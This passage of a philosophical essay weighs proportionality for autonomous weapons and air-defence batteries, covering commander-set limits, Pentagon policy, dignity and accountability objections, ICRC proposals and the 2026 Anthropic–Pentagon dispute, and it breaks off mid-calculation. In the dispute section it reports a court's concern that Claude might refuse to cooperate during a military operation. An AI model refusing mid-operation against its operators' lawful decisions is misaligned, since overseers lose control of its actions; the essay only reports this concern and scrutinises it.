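She expects two harms to make the total negative. The first is hatred, which would make peace harder to negotiate. She argues that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia angered local people and helped militants recruit, and that an enemy might take the use of machines to mean that its people are not worth sending a soldier to fight. She notes that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while about two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. She thinks hatred would make robotic wars more like civil wars. The second harm is an arms race that would make war easier to start. She concludes that a state may have to put some of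 its people in harm's way, which she admits is counterintuitive.

The obvious reply is that the machines act for people who do have a right to defend themselves. A resident who switches on an automatic interceptor is protecting her own life, just as she would be if she aimed it herself. McMahan's definition of proportionality supports this reply because it compares defence with submission. If the state submitted, the machines would not be protecting its people, so their success at protecting them is no reason to treat the threat as small.

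The reply does not address Roff's argument about later rounds, but the evidence for that argument is thin, and she calls it conjectural herself. The drone strikes she cites were attacks on militants in other countries, and an interceptor over a state's own city seems much less likely to cause the same anger. She also does not estimate the benefits of stopping an aggressor, so it is hard to tell whether the later harms would exceed them. Many of those harms also depend on other people's choices. McMahan thinks harms that others inflict in response to a defender's act should count, but for less than harms the defender causes directly.

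Acting for others also has limits as a justification for harm. McMahan imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself, even at the expense of innocent people. Her duty to protect him does not allow him to harm bystanders in ways that would otherwise be wrong. He argues that, likewise, a state's duty to its citizens cannot give its soldiers new permissions to harm foreign civilians. That duty would not seem to give a machine such permissions either.

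The machine therefore has at most the permissions of the people it serves. For the people in the northern district, these may be limited, since the only exception McMahan considers to his rule about bystanders is for someone protecting a person as close as their own child. A city's battery also serves the southern district, so it cannot simply adopt the northerners' preference for their own lives. If the debris would fall on a village across the border, Hurka would let the government favour its own civilians to some extent, but under McMahan's argument about the errand it could not.

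### When enough lives are at stake

Few people who hold this view think that rights can never give way. McMahan says most philosophers accept that killing an innocent person can be permissible if it is necessary to prevent a much greater harm to others. To illustrate, he supposes that a defender may kill five people, but not six, as a side effect of saving 100. Killing five as a means of saving 100 would be clearly wrong, and it might still be wrong if it saved 300, but not if it saved 10,000. He says these figures are artificially precise.

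If a missile with a chemical warhead would kill 10,000 people and intercepting it would kill 50 in a district that was never at risk, the ratio is 200 to one, and almost anyone who accepts an exception for large numbers would fire. McMahan would not fire at two to one. The drone falls between these cases, and McMahan's and Rodin's accounts do not yield an exact ratio at which firing becomes permissible.

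A consequentialist can reach the same answer for a single launch by giving enough extra weight to deaths from fragments. But a fixed weight would not distinguish between the two interceptions over the city, or between the strike that kills civilians and the one that kills their medics. The consequentialist would have to make the weights depend on who benefits and how each person dies. Rodin thinks a richer form of consequentialism could do this, and asks whether a single theory might eventually cover both approaches.

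The rights view can also lead to more deaths. Under a five-to-one rule, the battery holds its fire and six people are expected to die instead of 2.2. This calculation treats expected deaths much like certain ones, an approach the philosopher Patrick Tomlin disputes. Small differences in the estimates can also change the result. If the interceptor worked 84 per cent of the time instead of 80, it would save just over five people for each one its fragments killed, and the rule would permit the launch.

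## The case for limits that people set before the machine acts

A battery that applied a five-to-one rule would still run the proportionality test itself. Zając would have people do most of that test instead. He accepts that software without human-level understanding cannot judge whether harm to civilians is excessive, but he thinks people can sometimes make that judgement in advance and confine the machine to the situations their judgement covers.

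Different agents can carry out the three parts of the test, and Zając adds that they can do so at different times. The estimate of civilian harm has to be recent because people move. The value of a target often lasts longer, since a rail link that matters to the enemy today will probably matter tomorrow. A commander can therefore decide in the morning how much civilian harm an attack on the rail link would justify. In the afternoon, the machine estimates the harm and compares it with the commander's limit, which takes no moral understanding.

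Pilots already work in much this way. Senior officers know why a target matters and set the conditions for striking it, often without explaining the target's value to the crew. Zając sees no moral difference in giving the same conditions to a machine, and he thinks a machine would avoid one source of bias. A pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may underestimate civilian harm, perhaps without realising it. Zając does not claim that machines are free of bias in general.

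### Places without civilians

The simplest limit is to use the machine only where there are no civilians to harm by accident. The proportionality test applies only if civilians or their property are close enough to suffer harm and precautions cannot remove the risk. Zając suggests using the machine at sea or in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which they expect no civilians. A machine may be able to take more precautions than a soldier, such as letting the enemy shoot first, because nobody dies when it is lost.

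The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso thinks such tight restrictions would make autonomous weapons pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that one aircraft could have several modes. A fighter jet might carry a pilot for complicated ground attacks and fly itself where there are no civilians.

He also expects almost all aerial targets to be unproblematic. That is plausible for a fighter over the ocean, but not for a drone over a city. The area without civilians has to include the ground beneath the interception, and a battery defending a city has little ground without civilians.

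### Strikes that a commander has already judged

Where civilians may be present, a commander can choose the target and decide how much civilian harm would be excessive. The machine then attacks only if its estimate of that harm stays below the level the commander set. Armed forces already use similar casualty cut-offs for strikes by human crews.

These judgements go out of date at different speeds. Zając would have the machine strike within hours, or perhaps a day, as a pilot usually does. The rail link will probably keep its value for that long, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. If it does, the ceiling would permit civilian deaths for almost no military gain.

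A ceiling is also not enough by itself. Suppose the commander accepts up to three civilian deaths, and the machine could attack at two o'clock, with two expected deaths, or at four o'clock, with none. The ceiling permits both attacks, but necessity requires the later one if the target will still be there and waiting has no disadvantage. The commander therefore also has to tell the machine to look for the least harmful option within the ceiling. Arkin's governor did not look for the least harmful option, because it accepted the first permissible weapon.

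### A price tag for each type of equipment

Commanders cannot pick out every tank in a war individually, so Zając proposes a "price tag" for such targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how much civilian harm they would accept to destroy a typical tank in a given sector, with other figures for artillery or supply trucks. A machine could then search the sector and attack any tank if it estimated that the harm would be below that limit.

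Setting limits in advance depends on the military lawyer William Boothby's claim that people can know beforehand some of the advantage of destroying a type of object. Destroying a tank nearly always weakens the enemy. It may also open a road for an offensive, but the machine cannot determine whether it does, so people set the limit as if that extra value were zero. The machine would therefore hold its fire in some cases where a well-informed commander would attack.

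However, the tank may be a wreck. Zając admits that machines are likely to miss this, and says commanders must allow for such errors. Suppose a commander would accept one expected civilian death to destroy a working tank, but one in five tanks the machine finds is an abandoned wreck. If destroying a wreck is worth nothing, the commander should accept only about 0.8 expected deaths per strike. Zając would put the figure slightly higher because destroying a wreck stops the enemy from recovering it.

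Legal scholars have objected to setting such limits at all. Marcus Wagner argues that nobody can work out beforehand what destroying a radar station at a particular moment will be worth. Zając agrees that nobody can do this outside the context of a war, but thinks it can be done a few hours before an attack. Commanders already judge attacks with artillery shells and torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck objects that no one can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając accepts that there is no exact number, but thinks reasonable people would nearly always call 100 civilian deaths excessive for destroying one tank, and usually wouldn't call one death excessive.

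That leaves a wide range, and a commander must choose one figure from it. If she chooses badly, the machine applies her mistake to every tank in the sector. But lawyers can inspect a written figure before anyone uses it, and she can lower it the following week. Zając compares such figures to the formulas specialists wrote for distributing COVID vaccines, which few people would have wanted to replace with each local doctor's intuition.

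Small harms can also add up. If the limit is one expected death per tank, a machine that finds 60 tanks may cause 60 expected deaths, even if the commander never considered whether the operation justified that many. Gillard's advice to assess linked targets together suggests also setting a limit for the whole mission.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths for each type of target suits air defence less well. A tank has some military value almost wherever it is, but the value of stopping a drone depends mainly on the people it would have killed. The same model of drone may be heading for an apartment block or an empty field. A single limit for that model would either let falling debris kill people to protect the field or let the drone reach the block. Commanders can still set limits in advance, but they need to base them on where the drone is likely to hit and who lives beneath the interception.

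### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest update in March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a replacement by early October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

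Under that text, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The Department of Defense exempts a defensive system from this review if an operator supervises it, it selects and engages "materiel targets" (equipment and not people), and it does one of two jobs:

- It provides local defence for an installation with people in it, or for a vehicle or vessel with people aboard. The attacks it intercepts must be "time-critical" (leaving very little time to respond) or "saturation" attacks (using enough weapons to overwhelm the defence).
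- It defends a deployed unmanned vehicle or vessel. Here the directive does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes the close-in systems that most navies have used for decades to intercept missiles. These systems fit Zając's position fairly well because a ship at sea usually has few civilians nearby.

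A base in a town is different because there may be people under the interception. None of the exemption's conditions concerns them, though the directive separately requires users to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. It is also unclear whether a battery defending a whole city would count as defending an "installation".

In 2012, the Department of Defense limited the exemption to supervised systems that defended manned installations or platforms and did not select humans as targets. In 2023, it added the defence of unmanned vehicles and vessels. An exempt system may therefore endanger bystanders to save a machine, which is harder to justify than endangering them to save people, unless losing the machine would put people at risk.

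Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows systems that choose their own targets while an operator supervises. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but it does not define that judgement. Supervision is also a useful safeguard only if the operator notices errors in time.

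### Spring guns and automatic retaliation

Property owners set limits for dangerous devices long before radar. One such device is the spring gun, which fires when someone trips a wire or opens a door. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa considered a shotgun that Edward Briney had tied to a bed in an unoccupied farmhouse after years of break-ins. He aimed it at the bedroom door, low enough to hit an intruder's legs, and posted no warning. Marvin Katko came in to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and was seriously wounded in the leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the court upheld the award.

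The court relied on the rule that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. Briney could not lawfully have shot a petty thief to protect some jars, so he could not lawfully set a gun to do it.

Briney had limited his gun to one room in a house where nobody lived. He meant it for thieves, but it fired when the door moved and would also have shot a firefighter or a lost child. Katko was in fact a thief, and the force was disproportionate even against him. A machine's limits may likewise permit too much harm to an attacker, and its sensors may mistake someone else for one.

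The Iowa rule could be applied to Zając's machines, which would then be allowed to fire only when a commander on the spot, with the same information, could lawfully do so. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply the rule in criminal cases, reasoning that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but a device cannot.

Some philosophers have asked whether a person may inflict more harm through a device set in advance than in person. Larry Alexander's "The Doomsday Machine" (1980) considers a device that automatically responds to wrongdoing with far greater harm. Everyone has been warned beforehand and can avoid the harm by obeying the law. Alexander uses the case to question whether proportionality limits such a threat.

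In "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985), Warren Quinn imagines devices that people switch on for protection and that later penalize wrongdoers without further human choice. The penalty comes too late to prevent or undo the wrong. Quinn argues that if people had a right to create the threat for their own protection, the penalty can be justified too. He uses this argument to explain why people may punish one another.

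A system that automatically fired missiles at a drone's launch site would raise Quinn's question. The missiles could not save anyone the drone had already killed. The defender could justify firing them on the grounds that they might prevent later attacks. If there were no later attacks to prevent, the defender would have to argue that the system had deterred earlier ones.

A warning probably cannot do so much. If someone put up a sign saying he would kill anyone who pinched him, killing a pincher would still seem disproportionate. Even if a warning did expand what a defender may do to an attacker, it could not expand what he may do to bystanders. Neither a family living beside the launch site nor a woman asleep under an interception can avoid harm by obeying the law. Alexander's and Quinn's arguments therefore loosen, at most, narrow proportionality.

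### When the facts change

The main objection to limits set beforehand is that the facts can change before the machine acts. A commander may approve a strike on an enemy headquarters at noon, but by three o'clock the enemy may have left and a family moved in.

Zając's machine could in principle detect the family, because it estimates civilian harm shortly before attacking. It would have much more trouble detecting that the building no longer matters. Price tags partly avoid this problem because they count only the value that a type of equipment nearly always has. A ceiling for one particular building can't rely on such a stable value, so the time limit matters more.

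Short time windows reduce both risks. Suppose a commander has checked that an area is empty, and civilians have an independent 5 per cent chance of entering it each hour. The chance that civilians have entered is 5 per cent after one hour, about 46 per cent after 12 hours and about 71 per cent after 24. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or get further input from an operator. The requirement sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

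Smaller areas are easier to check and usually contain fewer unexpected people, but they can still be full of civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators reportedly directed the drone to a gas station, where its software chose a target, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died. The operators had narrowed the area to a single site, but they should have expected civilians there.

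Recall lets people respond to changes they did not foresee, but it needs a working connection and enough time. Zając acknowledges that communications problems and the speed of fighting are the main reasons for using autonomous weapons. He suggests that a machine whose connection can carry only small amounts of data should send its estimate of civilian harm to a commander and wait for her decision. He thinks a machine with no connection is in the same position as a pilot or submarine crew acting on old orders.

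That comparison is fair when neither the machine nor the crew could have detected the change. But a pilot who sees people waving white flags can understand what has happened even if nobody mentioned flags in the orders. A machine may miss the change unless its designers prepared it for something similar.

A machine can also stop automatically when it loses contact with its operators. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required a version of this for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Such weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, and they were not to select new ones by themselves if communications failed. A drone hunting tanks can fly home. But if a battery defending a city stops firing, it leaves people exposed, and the attacker may have jammed the connection for that reason. Whoever sets the battery's limits therefore has to decide beforehand whether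 it should keep firing after it loses contact, and over which streets.

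## The case against letting a machine weigh lives

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think that no set of limits makes it acceptable for a machine to decide whether an attack is worth the lives it will take. They argue that a program cannot judge whether harm to civilians is excessive, that killing people on the basis of a calculation violates their dignity, and that nobody can properly answer for a death a machine chose to cause. Campaigners often make these arguments together, but a machine that judged as well as a person would weaken some of them much more than others.

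### Judging what is excessive

In "The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare" (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aiming point that would harm civilians least, and software already helps with it. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain is worth that harm. Sharkey thinks no sensor or formula can settle this, because there is no quantity to measure, and he would leave the decision to an experienced commander.

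Human Rights Watch argued in "Losing Humanity" (2012) that programmers could never foresee all the situations in which a robot would have to judge proportionality. Wagner (2012) concluded in *Autonomy in the Battlespace* that the law would permit autonomous weapons so rarely that they would be useless.

In "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro compares the decision to kill with a trial, in which a person has to weigh the evidence and interpret the law. He argues that people cannot delegate justice to an automatic process. On that view, letting a program decide would be unacceptable even if its verdicts always matched a good judge's.

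Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that "AI computes; it does not judge." Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person. His example is odd evidence for human judgement, because human judgement failed that day. But he did tell his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no program could have done.

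Officers and military lawyers could review a thousand decisions without knowing which came from commanders and which from software. If they found the software's decisions at least as reasonable, Sharkey and Human Rights Watch would have been wrong about what programs can do. Asaro's objection would still stand, because he also cares about who decides. But he would have to explain what a bystander loses when a machine makes the same decision a good commander would have made. If the answer is respect, or someone who can be held responsible for her death, his argument no longer depends on how well the machine judges.

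Such a review would be hard to trust, though. Without an objective legal standard for "excessive", reviewers could only compare each decision with their own opinions. Software that did well on a thousand ordinary attacks might still fail on an unusual one. These are good reasons to doubt a claim that a machine judges well, but they do not show that it is impossible for a machine to do so.

The argument also has less force against the machines Zając describes, because a commander has already made the value judgement for them.

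### Dignity

In "Shaking the Foundations" (2014), Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, and that allowing it to kill therefore violates human dignity. Asaro similarly thinks that whoever decides to kill must be able to consider what a human life is worth. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies must treat each other as persons. In "Robots and Respect" (2016), he suggests that sending a machine to kill people may fail to respect them in this way, though he accepts that this depends partly on how people interpret the act.

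This argument holds even if a machine judges as well as a person, because it does not depend on the machine miscalculating. It would fail only if the machine also understood what death means, and good decisions alone would not show that it did.

The same objection applies to older weapons such as landmines and artillery shells, which have no awareness of the people they harm. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, concluded in "Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity" (2019) that autonomous weapons can violate dignity but are not unique in doing so. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

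The argument is most persuasive when software picks a person as its target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

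An interceptor aimed at an unmanned drone does not target any person. A woman asleep where the debris will fall is counted only as part of a casualty estimate, and the same would be true if an officer made the decision using a casualty cut-off. If it is degrading to be a number in a forecast, it is degrading whether a machine or an officer uses the forecast.

Respecting dignity in this way could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that over a season, batteries under human control led to 30 civilian deaths and automatic ones led to 20. Someone who insisted on human control would have to tell the people of the city that ten more of them should die so that a person made each decision. Many residents would probably choose the automatic batteries, and it is their dignity at stake. A defender of the argument can reply that people have no right to waive their dignity, or that ten lives are too few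 to justify the insult, though the second reply implies that saving some larger number would justify it.

### Answering for the death

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be blamed for the deaths in it. He thought that when a weapon chooses its own targets, neither the programmers, the commander, nor the machine can fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would make mistakes, and they did not choose its targets. The commander sent it out but could not control whom it attacked. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

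Human Rights Watch made a legal version of this argument in "Mind the Gap" (2015). A commander who deliberately used a robot to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime. But if the robot killed them unexpectedly, prosecutors would struggle to hold the commander responsible, because commanders are liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, and a robot cannot commit a crime. Victims who sued the armed forces or the manufacturer might find both legally immune.

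The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats accountability as a separate subject but partly answers the question of who is accountable. It holds that a person always makes the decision to launch and must make sure beforehand that any strike the weapon might carry out while active would be lawful, whenever and wherever it happens. A commander who activates a weapon without knowing what it will attack is therefore at fault for activating it.

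Holding the commander responsible works best for simple machines. If a battery fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain course, its commander can predict what it will do and answer for it. A machine that judged as well as a person might be much harder to predict, as people are. A human subordinate who makes an unexpected decision can answer for it himself, but the machine could not. Better judgement would mean fewer wrongful deaths, but it could make each one harder to attribute to anyone. The argument about responsibility therefore still holds for machines with better judgement, and may become stronger.

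Whether it justifies a ban is less clear. Armies already cause deaths that are nobody's fault, as when a careful pilot makes an honest mistake. Simpson and Müller's comparison with a malaria drug suggests holding designers and regulators responsible for a weapon's overall error rate. States could also agree to compensate every victim without requiring proof of fault. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties on the states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. There would still be nobody to punish for some deaths, but the victims' families could sue.

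In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia after its software reportedly chose a target at a gas station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the strike to ask who intended the deaths. Outlook India reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia computer with software that appeared to select a target by visual recognition. Russia has not publicly confirmed this. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The software may still have chosen which tank to attack.

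The strike was an attack that neither stopped another weapon nor protected anyone nearby, so the three deaths are weak evidence of how automatic defences would perform. The strike is also a doubtful example of a responsibility gap, because whoever sent an armed drone to a gas station can be held responsible for that decision, even if nobody chose the tank. A court might find it harder to convict anyone if the deaths resulted only from the drone's failure to clear the building.

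### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. In an October 2025 paper, it proposes banning weapons whose effects a human user cannot understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing" and says the ban would likely cover weapons that use machine learning, as well as some swarms.

It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight can gain legal protection within seconds, and a sensor may not detect the change. A soldier laying down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it. Even people disagree about what some signals mean. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

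The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under these restrictions:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and incoming missiles.
- Users must limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- Users may activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it in time. If that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

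The paper treats missile defence as normal practice, and the ICRC does not ask states to give up the supervised systems that already protect ships and vehicles. The gas station would not have qualified as a target, because propane tanks are not military by nature.

However, many military objects have people inside them. The ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature includes tanks and fighter jets, so a machine could kill a tank crew but not a soldier walking beside the tank. The ICRC points out that states drew a similar line in 1997, when they banned mines that a person sets off but not mines meant for vehicles. The distinction makes much more sense as a safeguard against misidentification than as a protection of dignity, because a tank is easier to recognise than a surrender, but its crew have as much dignity as the soldier outside.

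Taken literally, the restriction on using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would also stop a city's battery from firing automatically at a missile over an apartment block, even though the missile is plainly military. A battery whose operator approved each launch would not count as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, so the city could still defend itself, but more slowly.

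### Where states stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding.

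The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

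According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts the supporters of a binding agreement midway through the talks.

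Some other governments take positions between supporting a ban and opposing one. Outlook India reports that China supports negotiations under the convention and says weapons must remain under human control. India prefers rules on the use and effects of autonomous weapons to a blanket prohibition on military AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A similar disagreement broke out in 2026 between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

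Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He also said the department had turned down an offer to work together on reliability. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated the concern about reliability the next day.

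These are objections to current technology. Anthropic did not claim that it is always wrong for a machine to kill, so its objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough and the safeguards existed, but Human Rights Watch's argument about dignity would remain.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". Breaking Defense quotes him demanding "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The department then declared the company a supply chain risk. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the department's 5 March statement that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied the same day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not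 operational decision-making".

In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out. But on 25 September, an appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk designation made under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. They did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Anthropic has challenged the decision, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products.

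### The cost of a ban on missile defence

Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that in early December, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to accommodate missile defence. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official describes a similar exchange about a nuclear missile, but places it at a January meeting.

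Michael argues that people may not have time to decide. In one of his scenarios, which Finviz reports, the United States has less than 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A rule requiring a person to approve each launch could then mean that nobody fires.

Waiting for human approval can also lead to more deaths in slower attacks. In the earlier example of a drone heading for an apartment block, it raised expected deaths from 2.2 to 4. Over 100 such drones, a rule requiring approval would add 180 expected deaths. The people in the apartment block could reasonably object to dying for someone else's principle. But if the operators' caution prevented even one launch that would have brought down an airliner with 200 people aboard, the rule would have saved more lives than it lost.

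Few opponents of autonomous weapons propose a ban this broad. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Ramos opposes them in ground combat but says they may work in "structured airspace". Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic granted an exception for using a laser to defend a military base against a drone swarm. He complained that he had to imagine every scenario in advance and ask for an exception for each.

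That complaint is reasonable, since nobody can list every emergency beforehand. But refusing to supply one company's AI model does not ban missile defence. The refusal would lead to deaths only if Claude could stop missiles that existing automatic batteries would miss, and Michael assumes in his question that it could.

A treaty with the ICRC's restriction on civilians would have greater drawbacks, because it would apply to every automatic battery defending a city, whatever software it used. States could avoid many of these drawbacks by exempting the interception of unmanned missiles and drones. The exemption would let a battery protect the apartment block, but it would also permit launches over people whom the missile did not threaten. It would not help if the battery mistook an airliner for a missile.

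## How sure a defender must be before using force

Suppose an air-defense battery shoots down an airliner, killing the passengers, because the battery's crew and software misidentified the plane as an armed drone. The mistake was reasonable, since the airliner had strayed from its route, the transponder that broadcasts its identity had failed, and drones had been arriving from the same direction all night. People disagree about whether the crew did anything wrong, and about how large a risk of this mistake a defender may take.

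### Facts and evidence

The law judges an attack by what there was reason to believe beforehand. Chapa contrasts such evidence-relative judgements with what the philosopher Derek Parfit calls fact-relative ones, which depend on what was true. Shooting down the airliner was justified only in the evidence-relative sense. If a careless crew fires at a blip without checking what it is and happens to destroy an armed drone, the launch is justified only by the facts.

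People who disagree about whether evidence can justify force would still agree that the crew of the first battery is not to blame. Those who think only the facts can justify force would say the crew acted wrongly but has an excuse, while those who think evidence can justify it would say the crew acted permissibly, even though the passengers had done nothing to lose their right not to be killed.

Lazar gives three examples in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. A defender shoots an attacker dead, not knowing that a button hidden under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. Another shoots an attacker in the leg to spare her life, but the bullet cuts an artery and she bleeds to death. A third could shoot the attacker without hitting the bystander beside her, but throws a grenade instead, and by luck both the attacker and the bystander survive. If we go by the facts, the two killings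 were unnecessary and the grenade was the best choice. Going by the evidence the defenders had reverses these conclusions and comes much closer to how most people would judge the three defenders.

Lazar also argues that there is nearly always some way to disable an attacker without killing her, even if the defender does not know what it is. If necessity depended on all the facts, including those the defender does not know, killing in self-defence would almost never be permissible. He calls this "a very short route to pacifism" and takes it as a reason to judge necessity by the defender's evidence instead.

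The philosopher Helen Frowe gives a different reason, which is that a defender must be able to use a rule before he acts, and he can't if it requires different conduct in situations he can't tell apart. She concludes that a defender may be justified in killing someone who only appears to be attacking him, although that person is not liable to be killed. Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe’s “Practical Account of Self-Defence”*, replies that people follow rules about facts all the time. For example, cooks can follow a recipe that calls for three cups of flour, not three cups of what appears to be flour. Similarly, a soldier told to fire at attackers will do the same as one told to fire at apparent attackers.

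Steinhoff is probably right about people, but the designers of defensive software have to decide how strong the evidence that a drone is armed must be before the software fires. A rule that depends only on whether the drone is actually armed does not set that threshold.

Whether permissibility depends on the facts or on the defender's evidence also affects what other people may do. Suppose an officer at another radar station knows that the object is an airliner. Steinhoff objects that if the battery's crew were acting permissibly, the officer would have no right to interfere. Frowe could reply that each person should act on their own evidence, so the officer should do what she can to stop the launch. If she can tell the crew what she knows, their evidence changes and they are no longer justified in firing.

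Her decision is harder if she cannot reach the crew and can save the airliner only by destroying the battery with them inside. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, defends a right to use force even against people who have every reason to believe they are acting permissibly. The force must reduce the harm they would do and be no more harmful than reasonably necessary. It must also be proportionate, with a stricter limit the less responsible they are. Her decision would be easier if the battery were unmanned, since nobody would die inside it, but she would still have to consider who would be left without protection.

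Frowe thinks self-defence deserves special treatment because it is urgent and defenders have no time to investigate. Steinhoff answers that the stakes are equally high on the other side, because a defender who acts too quickly may kill someone harmless, just as one who hesitates may be killed. An air-defence battery protecting an apartment block faces both risks, since residents may die if it holds fire, and the aircraft it shoots down may be an airliner.

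Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is objectively worse the riskier the act was by the killer's own sincere estimate, because riskier killings show more disrespect for the victim and make people less secure. Someone willing to kill at a given level of risk is also willing to kill at every lower level. If an air-defence battery is set to fire whenever the chance that its target is an airliner is 3 per cent or less, every airliner that its software rates at or below 3 per cent is in danger. Software has no sincere beliefs, so the estimate that matters would presumably be that of the people who chose the setting.

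### An airliner with 150 people aboard

In the earlier drone example, firing reduced expected deaths from 6 to 2.2, a saving of 3.8. Now suppose the object might be an airliner with 150 people aboard. If it is, holding fire harms nobody, while firing costs 0.8 × 150 + 1 = 121 expected deaths. Let *q* be the chance that the object is an airliner. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths only if

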